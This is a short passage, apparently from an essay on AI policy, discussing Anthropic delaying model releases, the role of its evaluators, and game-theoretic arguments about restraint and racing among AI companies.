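Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by November. But that month it announced it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, while Amodei was arguing that progress needed to slow down. Other companies, including Amazon, were still releasing strong models.

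Anthropic's pause is closer to Alexander's Plan C than to Irving's proposal, because the company can keep improving its models while it delays their release. The delay gives its safety staff more time and keeps new capabilities away from people who might misuse or copy them. But it also lengthens the lag that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless the evaluators inside Anthropic can tell its rivals that the company isn't using the pause to race.
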